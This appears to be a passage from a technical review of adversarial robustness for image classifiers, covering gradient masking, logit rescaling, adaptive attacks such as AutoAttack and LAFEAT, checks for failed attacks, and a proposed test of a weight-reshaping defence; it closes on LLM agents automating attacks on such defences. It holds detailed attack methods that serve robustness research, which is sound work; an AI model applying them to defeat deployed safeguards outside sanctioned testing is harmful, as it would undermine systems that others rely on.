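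| Defence | PGD | Best of the four older attacks | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 44.9% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 44.7% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6% | 46.3% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| Max-margin training | 48.0% | 46.4% | 43.8% | 41.5% |
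| Jacobian regularisation | 19.4% | 19.4% | 17.3% | 16.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.7% | 44.5% |

Adversarial interpolation appears far more robust than standard adversarial training when tested with PGD, but much less robust when tested with AutoAttack. AutoAttack, which predates the later version, also found more adversarial images than this form of the new attack. An ensemble that Jiang and colleagues built with their method lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than AutoAttack did. The new attack is therefore more useful for explaining why PGD fails than as a replacement for AutoAttack.

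The first three defences in the table use label smoothing, which trains the network to give every wrong class a small probability instead of zero. To test whether this causes the imbalance, the researchers trained networks with and without it. Label smoothing raised an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.9%, but accuracy under margin decomposition stayed at 0%. With adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2% but lowered it by 0.2 points under margin decomposition, so the apparent gains came entirely from masking.

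They think label smoothing pulls the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value, which leaves $z_{\max}$ with a small gradient. This is a kind of evening out, although it acts on the network's outputs and not on a layer's sensitivity. Suri and Evans' penalty on dominant units is closer to a spreading defence, and their network resisted PGD better than it resisted attacks aimed at particular units. An imbalance between the two terms could explain this, and their ratio would be easy to measure.

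### When the gradient rounds to zero

Defensive distillation showed that large logits can remove the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, the wrong class $w$ has a probability of

$$p_w = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}, \qquad g = z_y - z_w,$$

and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = p_w\,\nabla_x z_w + (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y .$$

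Since $p_y - 1 = -p_w$, this is the gradient of the margin loss multiplied by $p_w$. A larger gap $g$ shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. In exact arithmetic, this would not affect an L-infinity attack that uses only the gradient's signs. But networks often use single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits and cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about $1.4\times10^{-45}$.

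| Gap between the logits | Probability of the wrong class | Gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | Both terms survive |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | The term for $z_w$ survives, the term for $z_y$ is zero |
| 110 | $1.7\times10^{-48}$ | Both terms are zero |

At a gap of 20, the probability of the correct class is 0.999999998, which the computer rounds to 1. If the program computes the second term as $p_y - 1$, it gets exactly zero. The first term is tiny but accurate, so the attack can still raise the wrong class's logit, but it no longer lowers the correct one. This rounding begins at a gap of about 17. At a gap of 110, the probability of the wrong class is too small to store and becomes zero as well. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM and PGD don't move the image. A random start doesn't help unless it happens to reach a point with a much smaller gap. In half precision,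 a 16-bit format, both terms are already zero at a gap of 20.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, propose rescaling the logits at every step of the attack. Their loss is the cross-entropy of

$$\frac{t\,z}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the current gap between the two highest logits, which the program treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, the gap is always $t$, however large the network's logits are. An earlier version of the method set $t=1$. Yu and colleagues choose the $t$ that makes the factor in front of the most important part of the gradient as large as possible, so that rounding errors are small by comparison.

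They print a formula for this value, but both sides of it depend on $t$, so an attacker has to solve it numerically. With two classes and a correct answer, it simplifies to

$$t = 1 + e^{-t},$$

which gives $t \approx 1.28$. A gap of 110 thus shrinks to 1.28, and the probability of the wrong class rises from zero to 22%.

The most striking case in their experiments is a defence called neural level sets, tested on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified 81.3% of clean images correctly, and 79.1% under PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With the rescaled loss, accuracy fell to 40.1%. The C&W loss, which doesn't use the softmax, gave the same figure. So the attacker only had to change the loss, as with defensive distillation nine years earlier.

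For most of the other CIFAR-10 networks, rescaling lowered accuracy under L-infinity attacks by about 2 to 3 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors, but another possible reason is that, with more than two classes, the gradient is a weighted sum over all the wrong classes, and rescaling changes the weights. In one of their illustrations, the two highest logits are 3.8 and 3.6, and nothing comes close to rounding to zero. With $t=1$, the method multiplies the logits by five, which makes the attack focus on the runner-up class. This change in focus may well help the attack more than reducing rounding errors does. The choice of $t$ matters little, since the new version beat the old one by no more than 0.2 points on any of these networks.

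Rescaling also doesn't repair every kind of masking. Max-margin training is one of the six defences with imbalanced gradients. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 47.7% with the ordinary loss, 47.1% with the rescaled loss and 39.8% under AutoAttack.

### Does a spreading defence mask gradients?

Capping or enlarging the weights of a layer does not add a jump, a random choice or a loop, so it cannot obfuscate gradients in any of the three ways that Athalye and colleagues describe. Either change can, however, alter the size of the logits. In a ReLU network without constants, multiplying all the weights of one layer by 1.2 multiplies every logit by 1.2 and turns a gap of 20 into 24. Reaching a gap of 110 would take a factor of 5.5. Amplifying fragile kernels affects only part of the layer, and batch normalisation may cancel the effect, so removing the gradient completely would take an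 unusually large factor. The gradient is more likely to lose one of its two terms, because a gap of 15 needs to grow by only about a sixth for that to happen.

Other spreading defences limit the size of the logits. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a gap of 20 between the top two logits guarantees that no perturbation with an L2 length below 14, which is 28 times the usual budget, can change the answer. A gradient that rounds to zero in such a network would be a sign of real robustness. Schotthöfer and colleagues' penalty on uneven singular values gets smaller when all the weights shrink, so if it affects the size of the logits at all, it tends to reduce it.

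When spreading defences and their relatives show signs of masking, something other than evenness can usually explain it. Bender and colleagues' network has random weights, and the channel weights in CAS jump when the predicted class changes. Fidel and colleagues trained their network to be flat around the training images, much as distillation seems to do. DeepDefense, from 2025, has fixed weights and no jumps, but it did far worse under an attack that aims for particular wrong classes than under PGD. The networks with imbalanced gradients behaved similarly. Aiming one of the attacks at each wrong class in turn lowered adversarial interpolation's accuracy from 52.9% to 37.5%. All these defences also involve training, which can shape the loss around the images in ways that a single edit to the weights cannot.

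Gradient masking could explain the main result for the fragile-kernel defence. Pravin and co-authors count an image as an attack on the fragile kernels if those kernels change more on average than the null ones. If the gradient rounds to zero, FGSM returns the clean image, no kernel changes, and the image does not count. The share of attacks on fragile kernels would then fall, as they report for the reshaped network, even if no attack had spread across the layer. Whether this happened depends on the size of the logits and the amplification factor, and they report neither. Counting the images that FGSM left unchanged would show whether it did.

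## How should such a defence be tested against an attacker who knows it?

Pravin and co-authors ran only FGSM against their reshaped network and reported no accuracy for it. A convincing test needs stronger attacks, chosen specifically for this defence. Researchers learned to build such attacks mostly by breaking each other's defences, and in the process they identified warning signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons.

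### What makes an attack adaptive

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adaptive attacker as one who uses the details of a defence to try to disprove its claims. The defender first has to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, the allowed change to the input and what the attacker knows. Without a threat model, no experiment could contradict the defender's claims.

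Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, they assume the attacker knows everything about the system except a small secret, such as a key. The defender must be able to replace this secret easily, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Against the fragile-kernel defence, the attacker would therefore have the final weights, the list of fragile and null kernels, and the values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$.

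Much of what the attacker knows about the defence is redundant once they have the network's final weights. The reshaping is a single edit, and the final weights determine every answer and gradient, so PGD on the reshaped network already attacks the complete defence. The attacker still has to adapt the step size, number of steps, loss and starting points, because the defaults come from experience with other networks.

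An attack can also be called adaptive and still be a poor test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the designers had run attacks they considered adaptive, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences.

One of the thirteen, mixup inference, blends each image with several others and averages the network's outputs. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 against an attacker who ignores the blending, and about 57% against an adaptive one. Their adaptive attack averaged the perturbations from several PGD runs, each of which had failed on its own. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every step of a single PGD attack, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had 42.5%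 accuracy.

They recommend keeping an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and adding complications only when that fails. They also recommend a consistent loss, meaning that a higher loss must bring the attacker closer to a wrong answer. The change in the protected layer is a tempting loss for attacking a spreading defence, but it doesn't meet this requirement. In the four-unit example, unit B changed the most and had the least effect on the margin, so an attacker could maximise the layer's total change and still leave the answer correct.

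### Breaking an ensemble step by step

Ensemble diversity, another of the thirteen, is a useful comparison because it has no random choices, jumps or loops. It trains several small ResNets together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, in the hope that no single perturbation will fool them all. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual size.

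Tramèr and colleagues first looked for oddities in the published results. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble was more accurate than an adversarially trained network (30.4% compared with 27.8%), which they considered unlikely. In addition, an attack that differs from PGD only in starting at the clean image had done better than PGD with its random start. They suspected that the attacks had stopped too early, since the designers had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. They then strengthened the attack bit by bit:

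1. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%.
2. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. More steps made no further difference.
3. Three runs from different random starts lowered it to 7%.
4. For the remaining images, they switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the network already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the clean image. This left 5%.
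5. Repeating that attack on the surviving images left 0%.

None of these steps used anything specific to the ensemble's training. A smooth, fixed network can look robust simply because the attack was too short, and so can a network with a reshaped layer.

### AutoAttack as a minimum

AutoAttack takes most of these choices out of the researcher's hands. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

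- APGD-CE is AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same attack with a loss based on the margin.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It repeatedly estimates where the decision boundary lies and steps towards it while staying close to the original image.
- Square uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

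The current standard version aims the second and third attacks at particular wrong classes. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

The second attack maximises the difference of logits ratio,

$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number cancels out. If a spreading defence makes the logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, this loss still works.

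A fixed suite of attacks can't cover every new design. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues ran two AutoPGD attacks on a network with k-winners-take-all layers. Its accuracy was 35% under one and 28% under the other. A PGD attack that averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image reduced its accuracy to 9%. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 copies against an adversarially trained network of the same kind and lowered its accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

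AutoAttack should be more reliable on a reshaped network, which has no such jumps. But it is only a minimum test, because none of its four attacks accounts for what happens in the protected layer. The accuracy measured under AutoAttack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower.

### Checks for gradient masking

Some results are impossible if the attacks work properly. A white-box attacker, for instance, can also run any black-box attack and so should never do worse. Carlini and colleagues turn such relations into checks:

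| Check | Expected result | What the opposite suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps instead of one | The attack succeeds more often | The iterative attack has an error, or the gradients mislead it |
| Twice as many steps | The success rate stays the same | A rise means that the attack had not finished; a fall means that it is unstable |
| A larger budget | The attack succeeds more often | The attack gets stuck |
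| An unlimited budget | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack misses adversarial inputs that certainly exist |
| A gradient-free attack | It succeeds less often than a white-box one | Gradient masking |
| Images made on a similar network | They succeed less often than a direct attack | Gradient masking |
| At least 10,000 random perturbations per image | They succeed less often than a white-box attack | The white-box attack misses adversarial inputs that are easy to find |

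An attacker with an unlimited budget can defeat any defence by replacing the image with one from another class. Even an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

A defence that used error-correcting codes failed this check. It combined many networks, each of which answered a different yes-or-no question about the class, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. They took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against masking, although accuracy should have fallen to 10%. Tramèr and colleagues found that a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the chain and attacked with a margin loss, targeting each wrong class in turn and restarting five times. At a budget of 0.031, this attack reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below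 5%.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend making these comparisons image by image. Suppose a gradient attack fools a network on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and a black-box attack fools it on images 41 to 80. The gradient attack looks stronger because it reduces accuracy to 40%, while the black-box attack reduces it to 60%. But the black-box attack fools the network on 20 images that the gradient attack missed, so the network is robust on at most 20% of the images.

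Passing the transfer check is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Attacks also need enough steps. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, white-box attacks generally converge in 100 to 1,000 steps, according to Carlini and colleagues, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, so a gradient-free attack that stops after a few hundred can't reveal much masking.

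### Indicators of attack failure

These checks compare the results of different attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead examine how a single attack runs, and they define six indicators that a program can compute:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Replace the faulty step with a smooth approximation |
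| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many such points |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial image but returns a later one that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
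| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute network but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found that silent success was a bug in the PGD code of four popular libraries. Evaluations that used this code may therefore have overstated robustness because of the bug, rather than any fault in the defence.

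They re-examined seven defences with flawed evaluations, using 100 test images for each. Every original attack triggered at least one indicator. The original attacks had left the defences with between 32% and 95% accuracy, but after the remedies were applied, none exceeded 9%. No indicator triggered when PGD was run on an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

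The first and fourth indicators are the most useful for a reshaped layer. The first would show whether larger logits had made the gradient vanish, and the fourth would have flagged the ten-step attacks on ensemble diversity. Pintor and colleagues stress that a better attack may still exist even if no indicator triggers.

### Attacking through the hidden layers

The usual attacks follow the loss at the network's final output. *LAFEAT* also uses the outputs of a hidden layer. An earlier paper, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), had reported that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable. In 2021, Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, turned this into a stronger attack on the input:

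1. Freeze the defended network and attach a small linear classifier to each block of layers. It receives the average of every channel over its positions.
2. Train these added classifiers on ordinary images.
3. Choose the block whose classifier helps the attack most.
4. Run a version of PGD on a weighted mix of two sets of logits, one from the final output and one from the added classifier. Divide each set by its own margin first, so that neither is too large or too small.
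5. Try several weights, and count a success only if the complete original network gives the wrong answer.

If the added classifier is already wrong, the attack targets only the final output. Dividing by the margin is the rescaling from the previous section with $t=1$.

Yu and colleagues tested 20 published CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity budgets of about 8/255. A selection shows the pattern:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
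|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.0% | 52.3% | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.8% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 73.1% | 36.5% | 35.2% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 93.3% | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.8% | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The gaps between PGD and LAFEAT are very large for some defences, but AutoAttack had already closed most of them. LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on all 20 networks, by less than 0.2 points on 12 of them and by at most 2.3 points. It also needed less computation, with up to 6,000 passes through the network per image compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack.

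The hidden layers account for only part of this. Yu and colleagues also used a better loss, shrank the step size during the attack and targeted particular classes. In a comparison on 14 of the defences, the full attack beat AutoAttack on all 14, and the version without the hidden layer beat it on nine. On a network with ordinary adversarial training, adding the hidden layer lowered accuracy only from 41.21% to 41.05%.

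An unlimited attack that fails, one of the six indicators, is a good reason to look for a better attack, but it doesn't show that the robustness figure is far off. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD on six published robust networks and found that unlimited attacks sometimes failed on every one, so they called these evaluations unreliable. For the network by Carmon and colleagues, which also learned from unlabelled images, the attack failed on up to four images out of ten. But even a much longer run of LAFEAT lowered that network's robust accuracy only from 59.5% under AutoAttack to 59.4%.

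Attacks through a single layer are a natural test for a defence that alters that layer, and they had already exposed weaknesses in CAS and in Suri and Evans' network. But LAFEAT doesn't transfer directly to the fragile-kernel defence, because that defence reshapes the first layer. Kernels there respond to edges and colours, and their averages over the whole image contain little information about its class, so a classifier trained on them would not help the attacker much. In most of the tested networks, the next-to-last block was the best one to attack.

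### A test for a spreading defence

A fair test starts with the choice of networks. For CIFAR-10, it would compare four versions, each trained several times from different random weights:

- the original network
- the reshaped network
- an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy as the reshaped one, for example from an earlier point in training
- a network with the same cap and amplification applied to randomly chosen kernels

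The third version is needed because reshaping may lower clean accuracy, and a less accurate network can differ in robustness for unrelated reasons. The fourth shows whether the defender's choice of kernels matters. The researchers should also decide in advance whether to re-estimate the batch normalisation statistics after reshaping, since re-estimating them could cancel the amplification.

All four networks then face the same attacks:

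1. AutoAttack, followed by PGD with a margin loss. PGD aims at each of the nine wrong classes from ten random starts, and the number of steps doubles until the success rate stops rising.
2. PGD that starts along the directions to which the reshaped layer is still most sensitive.
3. PGD that starts by disturbing the kernels that are fragile *after* reshaping.
4. Adversarial images made on the original network, with a large margin for the wrong class.
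5. A long run of Square, and an attack that sees only the predicted label.

For the second attack, write $W$ for the first convolution as one large matrix, $v_j$ for the input direction with the $j$-th largest singular value $\sigma_j$, and $u_j$ for the matching output direction. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the layer's output along $u_j$ by

$$u_j^{T}W\delta = \sigma_j\, v_j^{T}\delta .$$

The largest movement along a direction $v_j$ comes from $\delta = \pm\epsilon v_j$ within an L2 budget $\epsilon$, and from $\delta = \pm\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v_j)$ within an L-infinity budget. The attacker can compute these starting points for, say, the top 20 directions, clip them to the valid pixel range, and run PGD from each to maximise the margin loss as usual. Applying the convolution and its transpose repeatedly to a random image finds the strongest direction of the whole layer. The singular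 values of the small kernel matrix are not enough for this, because the kernel acts on overlapping patches.

The extra starting points may add little, because the input gradient already favours directions that the layer enlarges and that later layers respond to. They matter if the gradient at the clean image is misleading, as it is for the networks with imbalanced gradients that Jiang and colleagues studied.

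The third attack requires repeating the removal test, because the network may depend most on different kernels once the defender has enlarged some and shrunk others. The attacker maximises the change in one of the newly fragile kernels for a few steps, then switches to the margin loss. The fourth attack should work especially well here, because transfer depends on how similar two networks are, and the reshaped network differs from the original in only one layer.

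An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The budgets should cover L1, L2 and L-infinity, because an even layer can help against one and not another. For networks without adversarial training, the budgets have to start well below the usual values, because at 8/255 both the original and the reshaped network would probably score close to zero. Plotting accuracy from a budget of zero up to one that brings accuracy to zero avoids this problem and also provides a check for masking.

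Random noise can test both the attacks and the explanation behind the defence. If noise within the budget fools the network where the attacks fail, the attacks are poor. To test the explanation, researchers can calculate the effective support of the changes in the layer's units for each image under attack, under noise of the same size, and under the adversarial perturbation of a different image. If reshaping spreads all three kinds of change equally, it has changed how the layer responds in general and has not specifically redirected the attack.

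The number of images limits what the test can detect. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 images, 1.6 points with 1,000 and 0.5 points with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Many of the gains in this literature are only two or three points, so testing them requires the full test set and several training runs.

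### What would refute the defence?

Reshaping does not make a network more robust if, under the strongest attack for each image, the reshaped network does no better than an ordinary one with equal clean accuracy, however evenly the attack spreads through the layer. The researchers should set the smallest gain that counts, say two points, before they run the test.

Other outcomes would refute only part of the claim:

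- If reshaping random kernels helps just as much, finding the fragile ones is pointless.
- If accuracy under attack rises but the attack is as concentrated as before, the defence works for some other reason.
- If the gain appears only with an L2 budget, the defender can claim robustness only to L2 attacks.
- If the gain appears against direct attacks but disappears against images made on the original network, it comes from gradient masking.

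A reshaped network that passes would still have to be measured against adversarial training. Applying the reshaping to an adversarially trained network and repeating the comparison would show whether the reshaping adds anything. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that made adversarial training worse, so an improvement can't be assumed.

### Where matters stand in 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that it covered more than 120 models. Because other attacks sometimes do better than AutoAttack, RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced for each model. It flags an entry as potentially flawed if the Square attack lowers accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks do.

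For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a spreading defence would have to approach the 75.28% scored by the best model in Bunzel's collection, though models newer than 2024 may score higher. That model was produced by adversarial training, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this method scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. An edit to the weights that took little compute would therefore be valuable even if it added only a few points.

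An expert can test such a defence quickly. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code to the final break, which it describes as fairly typical. But few people do this work. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated existing ones.

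AI agents could automate adaptive attacks, because a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and this is still true for a fixed suite like AutoAttack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an agent in *AutoAdvExBench*, on published defences and on simplified ones written like homework exercises. The agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

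The gap suggests that untidy research code caused much of the difficulty. These results date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since, so current agents would probably break considerably more defences. An agent that breaks a reshaped network within the stated budget refutes its robustness claim just as a human expert would. But surviving an agent that breaks only one in five real defences is hardly evidence of robustness.
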